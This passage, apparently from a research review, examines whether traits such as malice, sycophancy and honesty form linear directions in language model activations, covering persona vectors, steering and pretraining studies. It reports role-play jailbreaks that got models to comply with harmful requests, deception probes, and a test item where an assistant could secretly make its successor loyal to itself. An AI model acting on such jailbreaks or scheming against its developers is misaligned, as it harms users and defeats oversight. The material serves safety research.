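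Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, if two models give exactly the same probabilities, a linear property holds in both or in neither. Under those conditions, the training method can affect linearity only by changing the predictions, so whether hostility has a direction at the last layer depends on the properties of hostile and friendly writing.

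### A model that isn't sure

Jiang and colleagues assume in their theory that each concept has two values and that each token reveals the value of every concept. Neither assumption holds for character, because people are honest to different degrees and the word "returned" doesn't reveal whether its writer is honest.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, relaxed both assumptions. Their concepts can have any number of values, and can include a speaker's intent or tone, which may shape a sentence without appearing in it. They derived an approximate formula for the context vector:

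λ ≈ A × (list of ln P(combination of concept values | text)) + constant

Here A is a fixed matrix, and the list has one entry for each combination of trait levels. Ten traits with three levels each give 59,049 entries. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one entry for each value of each concept, which reduces the list to 30 entries. Adding evidence about one trait then changes the context vector along directions that belong to that trait, much as the linear hypothesis requires.

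The approximation is good only when the concepts are almost certain given the text and the next token together (in the 2025 version) or given the text alone (in the 2026 version). They are seldom that certain when a model is reading about a stranger.

When a model is unsure about the writer, the same degree of suspicion can move the context vector by different amounts in different contexts. If the model assigns equal probability to a hostile and a friendly writer, and "fool" and "friend" are the only possible next words, the mixture formula puts the probability of "fool" halfway between its values for the two kinds of writer. In log-odds, this is 1.12 above the friendly value for the parking sentence and 1.44 above it for the recipe sentence, although full hostility adds 2.08 to both. If one context offered several such pairs of words, each with different starting odds, their log-odds would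 usually cover different fractions of the distance between the friendly and hostile values, so the context vector would follow a curve from friendly to hostile. The ends of the curve would still define a direction, and a straight line might approximate the curve fairly well.

A trait with more than two values may not fit on a line. Honest, evasive and dishonest people do fit on one if evasive people are midway between the other two in all their word choices. But if evasiveness has a vocabulary of its own ("to the best of my recollection"), the three form a triangle. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to such categories, representing each as a shape with a corner for each value.

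### Sarcasm and lies

Sarcasm breaks the assumption of constant shifts more badly. A hostile writer who is being sarcastic might call the man who blocked her drive "a real friend". Hostility raises the odds of "fool" when she writes plainly and lowers them when she is sarcastic. If the shift is +2.08 in plain contexts and −2.08 in sarcastic ones, and a quarter of the contexts are sarcastic, the average shift is 1.04. If half are sarcastic, the average is zero. Subtracting average activations at the last layer would then give no direction for hostility from this pair of words, even if the model predicted every hostile writer perfectly.

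Honesty always has this problem, because it raises the odds of the true word, and which word is true changes from one sentence to the next. When Tom tells Mrs Kaur about the wallet, honesty lowers the odds of "empty", because he took two hundred pounds out of it. If he had found the wallet empty, honesty would raise them. Some words, perhaps "frankly" or "trust me", do go with dishonesty whatever the facts are, but they account for only a small part of the trait's effect on word choice. So the softmax argument gives a decent reason to expect directions for hostility and deference, which raise the odds of much the same words on many topics, but hardly any reason to expect one for honesty.

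A network could still have a direction for honesty in an earlier layer. Later layers could combine it with a record of the facts, and the last layer would contain only the result. Joshi and colleagues' small transformers seemed to do something similar when they computed both the true and the false answer and chose between them according to the type of agent. But explaining such a direction would require a different derivation, because the softmax acts directly only on the last layer.

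### What happens in the middle layers

The theorems of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues apply only to the last layer, and Lee and colleagues warn against using them to justify claims about earlier layers. Yet most of the evidence for linear traits comes from those earlier layers. One study in Lee and colleagues' survey examined truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal, persuasion, pessimism and hallucination, and found that both probes and steering worked best at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model. Researchers who reported non-linear representations most often found them at the last layer, the opposite of what one would expect from the theory. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

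A trait may become a direction because each layer starts by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, and a direction takes the least computation to read that way. Lee and colleagues call this idea largely speculative. Frequency in training text may also matter. In one study they describe, a linear map could take a model from a country to its capital, which often appear together in training text, but not from a company to its chief executive, which appear together less often. If traits behave similarly, a common trait such as rudeness would be more likely to have a direction than a rare one such as a tendency to blackmail.

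Another of their examples shows how a feature that looks non-linear can turn out to be linear under a different description. Researchers trained a transformer on the moves of the board game Othello, then used linear probes to read which squares held black pieces and which held white ones. The probes were only 62% to 75% accurate. When the researchers instead probed for whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The relation between a piece's colour and whose piece it is flips every turn, just as sarcasm flips the meaning of "friend". A researcher who finds no direction for honesty may therefore have probed for the wrong variable, and might find one for something like "this speaker says what he believes".

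### Circles and spirals

For some features, no one has found a linear description. According to Lee and colleagues' survey, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. Three other language models place the numbers in two-digit additions on a spiral, and one kind of recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric layers.

When the days of the week lie on a circle, no fixed vector moves every day to the next. The step from Monday to Tuesday points almost the opposite way to the step from Thursday to Friday, so a vector that turns Monday into Tuesday would push Thursday back towards Wednesday. A linear probe could still learn to distinguish weekends from weekdays, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours and a straight line can separate them from the other days. So a probe's success on one distinction doesn't prove that the whole feature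 is linear.

Days of the week probably form a circle because Sunday leads back to Monday. Honesty has no such cycle, since someone who becomes more dishonest doesn't end up honest. A circle is therefore unlikely for most character traits, but a bend is quite possible. The step from honest to evasive may differ in direction from the step from evasive to dishonest, and the vector from honest to dishonest would then pass through states that don't correspond to any real writer. This may not matter much for small changes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a feature that is only partly linear is often linear enough to steer.

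## Extracting trait directions and measuring how compact they are

The theorems don't show whether malice or deference has a direction in the middle layers of a real chat model, so researchers have to check each trait separately. Many use a procedure that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The procedure starts from the name of a trait and a short description of it.

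### From a description to a vector

Suppose the trait is malice, which Chen and colleagues call "evil". Extracting its vector and testing it takes five steps.

1. Write contrasting prompts. A language model turns the description into five pairs of opposite instructions and a list of questions. For impoliteness, one instruction in a pair might tell the chat model to be harsh, and the other to stay respectful. The questions, such as the one about a neighbour's lost wallet, give the trait a chance to show without naming it.

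2. Collect replies and filter them. In the protocol as Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe it, 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction give 100 replies for each trait. A second model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. *Persona Matters* (2026), following Chen and colleagues, keeps a reply only if it scores at least 50 on both. Without this filter, a model that refused to play an evil character would add its refusals to the "evil" average.

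3. Subtract the averages. For each reply that passes, the researchers average the residual stream over the reply's tokens at some layer *l*. They then average over replies and subtract:

 v_l = (mean activation of replies with the trait) − (mean activation of replies without it)

4. Choose a layer. Every layer has its own vector, and researchers usually pick one near the middle or somewhat later. *Persona Matters* uses a layer at about half the model's depth for every trait, while *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses layer 20 of the 28 in Qwen 2.5-7B.

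5. Steer with a multiple α of the vector while the model writes new replies, and have a judge score them:

 h_l ← h_l + αv_l

The size of α means little by itself, because activations are longer in some models and layers than in others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore set the push as a fraction of the average activation length. A persona vector of (3, 4), for example, has length 5. If activations at that layer have an average length of 50, a coefficient of 0.1 gives a push of length 5, which is (3, 4). If the average length is 100, the same coefficient gives a push of length 10, which is (6, 8).

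A useful direction should also have a larger effect as the steering strength α increases. To check this, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) raises α from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5 and classifies how each trait responds.

According to *Where is the Mind?*, Chen and colleagues extracted seven vectors in each of two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The main three were for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). The others were for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. Adding the evil vector made a model behave worse, and subtracting it made the model behave better. The vectors tended to move together when developers fine-tuned a model, so they were not independent.

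### Mapping hundreds of characters

Seven vectors can't show how many dimensions characters need, because researchers chose the seven traits. Lu and colleagues started from characters instead. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, from gamer and consultant to oracle and hive. Each role had five prompts, and under each prompt the models answered the same 240 questions, such as how they viewed people who take credit for others' work. That makes 1,200 replies per role, or 330,000 per model.

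A judge sorted the replies into those fully in character, those that showed some of the role but in which the model still called itself an AI, and those that ignored the role. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations of the fully and partly in-character replies separately, keeping only groups with at least ten replies. A role could therefore produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". They then subtracted the average of all the vectors from each one and ran principal component analysis.

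| Model | Role vectors | Components needed for 70% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |

All three counts are tiny compared with the thousands of entries in the residual stream. The models come from different developers, so we can't tell from these counts alone whether larger models need more dimensions.

The first component is much the same in every model. Its loadings, which measure how closely each role's vector lines up with the component, have a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. Ghosts, bards and leviathans are at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. (Gemma's base model has nearly the same leading components.)

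The components after the first match less well across the three models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings, such as swarms and hives, to individuals, such as teenagers and amateurs, and its loadings in the two models correlate at 0.89. Their correlations with Gemma's loadings are below 0.61. On the third component, Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56, and Gemma's is nearly unrelated to either. The three models clearly share one axis, but they may not share a whole space of characters.

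These components account for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations from ordinary chat replies (Lu and colleagues used 18,777). The rest probably reflects the replies' topics and sentence structure.

### The Assistant Axis

The default Assistant is almost at one end of the first component, but not of the next nine. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it is 0.03 from the nearer end on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 on the others.

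Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over fully played roles. At the middle layer, the axis's cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 in every model. They recommend using this difference in other models because the first component there may represent something else.

The axis is the best-established dimension of character, but it mostly measures how far a model has moved from its usual role, not how good the character is. Leaving that role makes both good and bad characters possible. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful replies. Lu and colleagues had Qwen take on a role in its first reply and then asked it for something harmful. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful,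 but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52).

Steering along the axis changes who the model claims to be. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

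The researchers also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These jailbreaks told the model to become a character who would comply with harmful requests, and they worked between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time. Without them, the same questions produced harmful replies at most 4.5% of the time. Steering the model towards the Assistant made the jailbreaks much less effective.

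A constant push affects replies that need no correction, so Lu and colleagues also tried what they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's score along it and τ is the lowest score allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. An activation that scores 7 stays as it is, because the smaller of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0. One that scores 2 moves 3 units along the axis, to a score of 5. With the best settings, this reduced harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering the models' overall performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

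### What steering proves

Steering with a vector can change a trait even if the model doesn't use that vector's direction to represent the trait. Suppose the malice of a model's replies depends on the first entry of its activations, and their sentence length depends on the second. If the malicious replies in the extraction data also have longer sentences, the persona vector could be (3, 4). Adding it raises the first entry by 3, which makes the replies more malicious, so the experiment succeeds. But it also raises the second entry by 4, which only makes the sentences longer. Any vector that points even partly along the right direction will steer the trait if enough of it is added.

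Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from very early in pretraining that still steer the finished chat model, although their cosine with the final vectors for the same traits starts at only about 0.3. The model may use several directions for each trait, or it may use only one, with the early vector working through its component of about 0.3 along that direction. Their controls with random and shuffled vectors help rule out that any disturbance would have the same effect, but they don't distinguish between these two explanations.

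The layer at which steering works is also difficult to interpret. Beckmann and Butlin, in *Where is the Mind?*, note that steering is effective in a narrow band of central layers and does almost nothing in late ones. They take this as a sign that persona vectors act as switches, setting a course before the model works out what to write. But steering at a late layer can affect only the little computation that remains, whatever the direction represents, so many directions that aren't switches might show the same pattern.

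To show that a model relies on a direction, researchers have to intervene on variation that arises on its own. Activation capping comes closer to this than ordinary steering because it does nothing until a jailbreak has lowered the model's score on the axis, then restores the score to a typical value. The drop in harmful replies suggests that the lower score partly caused them. But the intervention had to cover 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, and about two in five of the harmful replies remained. Either the axis captures only part of what the jailbreak changes, or capping corrects it imperfectly.

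### Counting dimensions without a threshold

The counts of 4, 8 and 19 depend on the choice of 70%. The participation ratio avoids choosing a threshold. It uses the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which are the variances along the principal components:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio is 3 if three components have equal variance and 1 if only one has any variance. With eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, it is 10² / (64 + 1 + 1) = 100/66, or about 1.5. The first component covers 80% of the variance and the first two cover 90%, so a 70% threshold gives one dimension and a 95% threshold gives three. The participation ratio summarizes all three eigenvalues, but it gives very little weight to the two small components, one of which could represent honesty.

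In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) calculated this ratio, which they called the effective rank, for eight persona vectors in each of four models. It was 3.74 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 2.83 in a version of DeepSeek-R1, 2.68 in Phi-4-reasoning and 1.85 in a small Llama model from Nvidia. Eight random vectors would be nearly at right angles and have a ratio close to 8, so the persona vectors overlap a great deal.

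However, all eight are ways of working on a problem, such as planning, exploring and checking, rather than value dispositions, and we might expect a solver and a verifier to have much in common. The number of vectors also limits the result, since eight vectors can't have an effective rank above 8, even if the model has a thousand independent traits.

### How the counts can mislead

Vectors can overlap because of the prompts that produced them. Herrmann and colleagues compared replies to an instruction that asked for a way of working ("Respond like a strategic planner") with replies to one that forbade it. If each of the eight vectors is the sum of its own direction and a shared direction for something like "take care over the answer", with all these directions perpendicular and of length 1, the eigenvalues are 9 and seven 1s. The ratio is then 16²/88, or 2.9, even though each persona has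 its own direction.

Subtracting the average vector first would remove the shared part and raise the ratio to 7. Lu and colleagues do subtract it, but that removes only what all roles share equally. The model plays some of their roles more fully than others, and they deliberately included both full and partial performances, which may account for some of the variance along their first component.

The list of roles matters too, because variance depends on how many roles of each kind it contains. If every fantastical creature scores 1 and every ordinary person scores 0, the variance is 0.25 when half the roles are fantastical but about 0.05 when one in twenty is. The same axis in the same model then looks about five times less important. A language model helped to choose the 275 roles, so the list may well over-represent vivid stock characters and under-represent ordinary people who differ only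 in a trait such as honesty.

*PERSONA* (2026) tests whether the results depend on which model writes the contrasting prompts. Vectors from prompts by several models, including small ones, all steered LLaMA-3-8B successfully. But this test varies only the wording of the prompts, not the list of traits. Lu and colleagues say their list is probably incomplete and suspect that it misses some dimensions. One could check by adding roles from other sources, such as the characters in a thousand novels, and seeing whether the number of components levels off.

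Averaging is a bigger problem for the question of whether honesty is a single variable. A role vector averages up to 1,200 replies, so it can't show whether a librarian is honest about money and dishonest at work. Suppose each character departs from its overall tendency independently in each of the 240 settings, and these departures have 24 times the variance of the characters' overall tendencies. Averaging over the settings divides the variance of the departures by 240, which makes it a tenth of the variance of the overall tendencies. The principal components would then describe the overall tendencies well but miss nearly all of the variation in how the characters behave.

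Averaging is still the right way to find out how characters differ overall, and it removes much of the noise from the wording of individual replies. But even if a few variables describe the averaged roles, there could be many more that are specific to particular settings. To count those, a researcher would compute a separate vector for each role in each setting and test whether, for example, honesty about money and honesty at work shift the activations in the same way.

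### Probes with three inputs

A probe that learns to detect lies in one setting can be useful in another only if honesty has something in common across settings. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested this kind of transfer in Llama 3.2-3B, with a partial replication in an 8-billion-parameter model. They started from a known weakness of probes, which can rely on chance patterns in one dataset that don't occur in the next. A probe with thousands of inputs and only 120 examples can nearly always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

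Mahadik and Skapars reduced the probe's thousands of inputs to three. For deception, they had the model answer questions in eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. The questions were about what to leave out, for instance when handing over a project whose problems reflect badly on the speaker. They then found the principal components of the role vectors and gave the probe only each activation's scores on the first three. They did the same for sycophancy, with roles such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser.

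The first component cleanly separated the honest roles from the deceptive ones, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen the roles to differ in that way. The transfer results are more informative. The researchers trained probes on each of five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, then tested them on the others. For most pairs, probes with three inputs did better than probes on the full activations, and the improvement was largest where the full probes had transferred badly. The three-input probes sometimes did worse on new examples from the dataset they had been trained on, as we would expect if the full probes had relied on peculiarities of that dataset.

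This is mild evidence for a general component of deception, but the result for sycophancy is more mixed. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and full probes transferred well within each group but badly between them. A model might represent flattering someone's weak argument and endorsing someone's rash decision differently, even if people call both deference. Using the persona components improved transfer between the groups, so the groups do seem to share something. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether such groups reflect real differences in the model or come from how they built the axis.

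The gains may not come from the persona directions themselves, since reducing the inputs to any three numbers makes a probe less likely to fit accidental patterns in the data. Mahadik and Skapars plot the gains from random directions and from the datasets' own principal components for comparison, but they conclude only that persona components work better than full activations.

Herrmann and colleagues used their eight persona scores to predict whether a model would answer a test question correctly, but scores along random directions predicted this about as well. They then steered each model, paragraph by paragraph, towards the personas associated with correct answers. Accuracy rose in three models, by at most 4.4 percentage points, but fell from 53.0% to 38.5% in Phi-4-reasoning. Directions that carry information about behaviour may therefore not be a reliable way to control it.

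### Removing directions one at a time

If a trait is one direction, removing that direction should leave no sign of the trait. To remove it, we subtract an activation's component along it. For example, a text with activation (2, 2) scores 2.8 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.32, −0.24), which scores zero.

In iterative nullspace projection, a researcher trains a linear probe to detect a trait, removes the probe's direction from every activation, and trains a new probe on what remains. The researcher repeats these steps until a new probe does no better than guessing. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, by Ananya Malik and Mai ElSherief, applied the method to six personas in two chat models. The personas included using emoji, replying in Chinese and being frustrated.

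The probes took between 18 and 23 rounds to fall to chance in Llama3-8B-Instruct, and between 26 and 36 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The method can take several rounds to remove a single direction, so emoji use, which took 22 rounds, may have fewer than 22 dimensions. Suppose a persona adds (3, 4) to every activation and changes nothing else. Removing the direction of (3, 4) would erase the persona in one round. But if the second entry varies a lot between texts for other reasons, the best probe will rely almost entirely on the first entry. Removing that probe's direction leaves a difference of about (0, 4), which the next probe will find.

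The activations were also unsuitable for a test of character, because Malik and ElSherief averaged them over the prompt tokens, which included the instruction to adopt the persona. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the words "uses emoji", and some of the rounds may have only removed traces of those words.

After the last round in the Llama model, two kinds of non-linear classifier still recognised the personas 63% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So some information about the persona, or at least about the instruction, was stored in a form that no set of linear directions captured.

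Information that a probe can find may have little effect on what the model writes. Malik and ElSherief tested this for emoji by amplifying the directions they had found, starting with the first and adding the others in order. Replies contained 9.5 emojis on average with the first direction alone and 13.5 with all 22. The first direction therefore accounted for about 70% of the final number, and the other 21 mostly added to its effect.

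For the same persona, amplifying all 22 directions raised the emoji score in Llama by 71%, compared with 30% for adding a single persona vector. The larger increase may not come from using more directions, because the two methods also differ in how they intervene. Malik and ElSherief multiplied whatever persona signal was already in the activations, while the persona vector added the same amount however strong that signal was. They attribute the larger increase mainly to this difference. A fair test of how many directions matter would compare multiplying the signal along one direction with multiplying it along all 22, for a trait such as malice, using activations from the model's replies.

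## Checking whether the directions come from pretraining

Researchers found most of the directions described so far in finished chat models, so post-training could have created them. In post-training, developers train a model on many thousands of examples of a polite, harmless Assistant, and the model might well acquire a direction for malice while learning to avoid it.

If the directions come from pretraining, researchers should find them in base models, and early in training. The directions should still work after post-training, and changing the pretraining text should change the model's character. None of these findings would be enough on its own to show this. For example, recent web text includes a lot of chatbot output, so even a base model may have learned about the Assistant. A direction that appears very early may track something simpler than character.

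### Following four traits through pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied 17 published checkpoints, or copies saved during training, of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The first checkpoint was saved after 4.2 billion tokens and the last at the end of pretraining, after 6.1 trillion. The researchers looked for directions for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

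Base models don't reliably follow instructions to show a trait, so the researchers described a malicious or kind character called Alex and had the model finish a sentence about him, such as one that began with Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. They filtered the continuations and subtracted the averages as usual. To test a vector, they added it while the model continued 20 new openings with no description of Alex. A judge model scored these continuations for the trait.

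After 4.2 billion tokens, the model couldn't write coherently enough for the method to work. After 8.4 billion, its continuations were still incoherent or didn't show the trait. After 12.6 billion, the researchers could extract vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness, and all three steered the model. Those 12.6 billion tokens were 0.22% of pretraining by their count, but still roughly as much text as 100,000 novels. The directions may have existed earlier, since the method doesn't work until the model writes readable sentences.

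At the next checkpoint, the effects for evil and sycophancy were not statistically significant. From 29 billion tokens onwards, the evil vector worked at every checkpoint but did not clearly get stronger. Apart from one small effect at 29 billion tokens, the humour vector had no reliable effect until about 84 billion, and even at the end it raised the score by only 5 points.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, and the similarity rose steadily during training. A cosine of 0.3 is far higher than two random directions would have, but it means only about 9% of an early vector's squared length lies along the final direction. The network may have moved the same variable to a new direction as it trained, or the variable itself may have changed.

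There is some evidence that its meaning changed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil continuations by motive and found that sadism, or harm for pleasure, became more common early in training. Most of the evil was still instrumental at every stage, meaning Alex did harm to get something else.

### What survives post-training

The researchers then added vectors from the base model to the finished chat model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The table compares the first vector they could extract for each trait with the vector from the end of pretraining. They extracted the first vectors after 12.6 billion tokens of pretraining, except for humour, which took 21 billion. The numbers are increases in the judge's score, and an asterisk marks increases that were not statistically significant.

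| Trait | First vector, in its own checkpoint | Final vector, in its own checkpoint | First vector, in the chat model | Final vector, in the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 9.7 | 16.5 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| Sycophancy | 12.1 | 16.2 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Impoliteness | 16.9 | 38.1 | 0.8* | 9.6 |
| Humour | 1.2* | 5.3 | 0.2* | 1.2 |

The claim that very early vectors still steer the chat model holds for sycophancy, where the first vector had about two-thirds of the final vector's effect. For evil, the effect was statistically significant but only a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale, which makes no practical difference. Impoliteness vectors had no significant effect on the chat model until about 3 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining.

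Post-training had three stages, so the researchers could also check where the effects weakened. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates example conversations. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of replies to make the better one more likely. The last stage was reinforcement learning with rewards for results that a program can check, such as correct answers. The final evil vector raised the score by 24.0 points after the first stage, 12.6 after DPO and 11.3 after the last. For impoliteness, the figures were 20.0, 10.3 and 9.6. DPO therefore caused most of the weakening, though the same push along each direction still had about half its earlier effect.

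The earliest evil vector already had no significant effect after supervised fine-tuning, before DPO, so DPO doesn't fully explain why it failed. The vector from 29 billion tokens raised the score by 11.9 points at that stage, but DPO cut this to 2.9. So a direction found within the first 0.5% of pretraining can steer the chat model's malice before preference training, but is much less useful afterwards.

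The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Its first public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, which is too late to confirm the earlier date. Vectors for evil and impoliteness steered that checkpoint, while the effect for sycophancy was just short of statistical significance.

The result for evil was again the weakest when they moved the vectors to the chat model. Evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens did little, and even the final one raised the score by only 4.5 points, so part of the explanation must be that this chat model is hard to push towards evil. The other part is that the model changed during pretraining. The first evil vector raised the score by 10.9 points in its own checkpoint, but in the finished base model, before any post-training, it raised the score by only 2.8 points, which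 was not significant. The first sycophancy vector, however, raised the score by 8.5 points in its own checkpoint and by 16.1 in the finished base model.

### The same characters before and after post-training

Another approach is to compare a finished base model with its chat version. Lu and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 27B. They fed the base model replies that the chat version had written in the voices of their 275 roles, computed the base model's role vectors and ran the same principal component analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. The two models' vectors for each role had cosine similarities above 0.99, though these may be so high partly because all of a model's activations have a lot in common.

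Both versions of the model read the same replies, none of which the base model wrote, so any difference in wording between the pirate and the librarian was in both versions' input. The result is good evidence that the base model already distinguishes characters in much the same way when it reads, but it doesn't show that the base model uses these components to predict what a character will say next.

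Lu and colleagues also tried an intervention, which is better evidence on that point. They took the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models while these completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as".

When pushed towards the Assistant, the base models described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often and people with a religious purpose less often. The speakers also called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often. Other changes differed between the models. For example, Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less curious and less creative.

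The axis therefore describes a helpful person in the base model, rather than an AI. Lu and colleagues suggest that the Assistant starts from such human characters and becomes associated with AI during post-training. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training refines a character the network can already simulate.

### Adding stories about good and bad AI

Researchers have to change the pretraining text to show that it causes a disposition. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four base models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well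 in the other's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own. They had written synthetic documents to match one set of questions, based on articles, but none to match a second set, based on textbooks. The table gives the percentage of bad choices:

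| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good AI had a very large effect, which carried over to questions that no document had covered, while the documents about bad AI had a small effect that didn't carry over. One reason for the difference may be that the models trained on ordinary text and on documents about bad AI both scored close to 50% on average, the score expected from random guessing. Scoring much higher would take a consistent preference for bad actions, which the documents about bad AI, at 1% of the training text, did not produce.

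Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about good AI. The model whose pretraining included text about bad AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that post-training may more easily correct behaviour that was already common in a model's training text.

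This is the strongest evidence here that pretraining text affects an assistant's later behaviour, but the main experiments didn't measure any directions. The text could have changed a shared variable for malice, or the models could have learned a more specific fact about how AI systems behave in this kind of story. Training on text about good AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment, which slightly favours the narrower explanation, since we might have expected some protection if the training had made their character more robust in general. The choices were also simpler than real decisions, and the researchers could afford only one training run for each condition.

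The timing of the text matters too. Adding 500 million tokens of good-AI documents at the end of base-model training worked nearly as well as mixing in about ten times as many throughout. After post-training, the model that got the documents at the end made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other. This is consistent with persona vectors appearing early, because a network could acquire a variable for malice in its first weeks of training and learn only at the end what value to give an AI assistant.

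The four models are public, so researchers could check this by extracting an evil vector from each. If the text changed only the Assistant's place on a shared scale, the four vectors should be similar, but the Assistant's score along them should differ between models. If the text created a separate variable for the conduct of AI systems, steering with a vector extracted from stories about people should have little effect on the Assistant's choices.

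### Training further on one kind of text

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, varied the training text without choosing it for its moral content. They continued pretraining the base model Llama-3-8B on 11 collections of about 69 million tokens each, including legal documents, classic literature, biomedical papers and programmers' forums. They gave every model a Big Five personality questionnaire with about 1,000 items.

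The changes were small. The largest was in extraversion, which fell from 3.33 to 2.91 in the two models trained on discussions of technology and code. Individual answers had standard deviations of about 1.1 to 1.6, so that drop is roughly a third of a standard deviation. The model trained on literature scored 0.39 lower on neuroticism than the original, and the one trained on legal documents scored 0.36 lower on openness.

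Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to the models' "experiences", but extraversion fell in all 11 models, so the drop probably comes in part from the extra training itself. Comparing the 11 models with one another avoids this problem, and their extraversion scores differ by at most 0.25. A better control would be another copy of Llama-3-8B, trained for the same time on a mixture of all the collections.

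It's also unclear how much the questionnaire scores reflect personality. Answers are scored from 1 to 5, so random answers would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The original model's averages were between 3.07 and 3.33, with standard deviations between 1.32 and 1.44. A model could get these scores by having a balanced personality or by barely understanding the task.

Wang and colleagues explain the scores by features of the text, but their explanations change from case to case. They expected commands to make a model more extraverted. The mathematical collection had the most commands but didn't have this effect, and they attribute the agreeableness of the model trained on it to the "we" of academic prose. Programmers' forums also use a lot of personal pronouns but produced a less agreeable model, which they attribute to frustration in the forums. With five features and only 11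 collections, it is easy to find an explanation for any result afterwards. The study is weak evidence that pretraining text shapes personality, and it provides no evidence about directions because the researchers didn't examine activations.

### Hostile words or hostile people

Even if a direction comes from pretraining, it may represent the words in a text rather than the person writing it. A network trained on only 12.6 billion tokens might have learned that "kill", "hate" and "suffer" tend to occur near one another, and have a direction for text that contains such words. The descriptions of a malicious Alex use many of these words, while the descriptions of a kind Alex are about helping people. Subtracting the averages would then give a vector for hostile vocabulary. Adding it would produce violent sentences, which the judge would score as evil.

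The random and shuffled controls can't rule out that the original vector tracked hostile vocabulary rather than malice. Shuffling the labels "evil" and "kind" among the continuations also mixes the hostile words into both groups, so the shuffled vector would fail to steer in either case.

Their examples of steered text from 21 billion tokens into pretraining make the simpler explanation look quite plausible. In one, the model has to continue a sentence about Alex assessing an overly optimistic plan. A sycophantic Alex would praise the plan. In the steered text, somebody instead flatters Alex by telling him that he has "the greatest potential for achievement", and the judge gives this 77 out of 100 for sycophancy. In an example for impoliteness, the rude remarks come from a narrator who complains about Alex's lack of experience. The vectors seem to have brought the right kind of language into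 the passage without making Alex the one who uses it.

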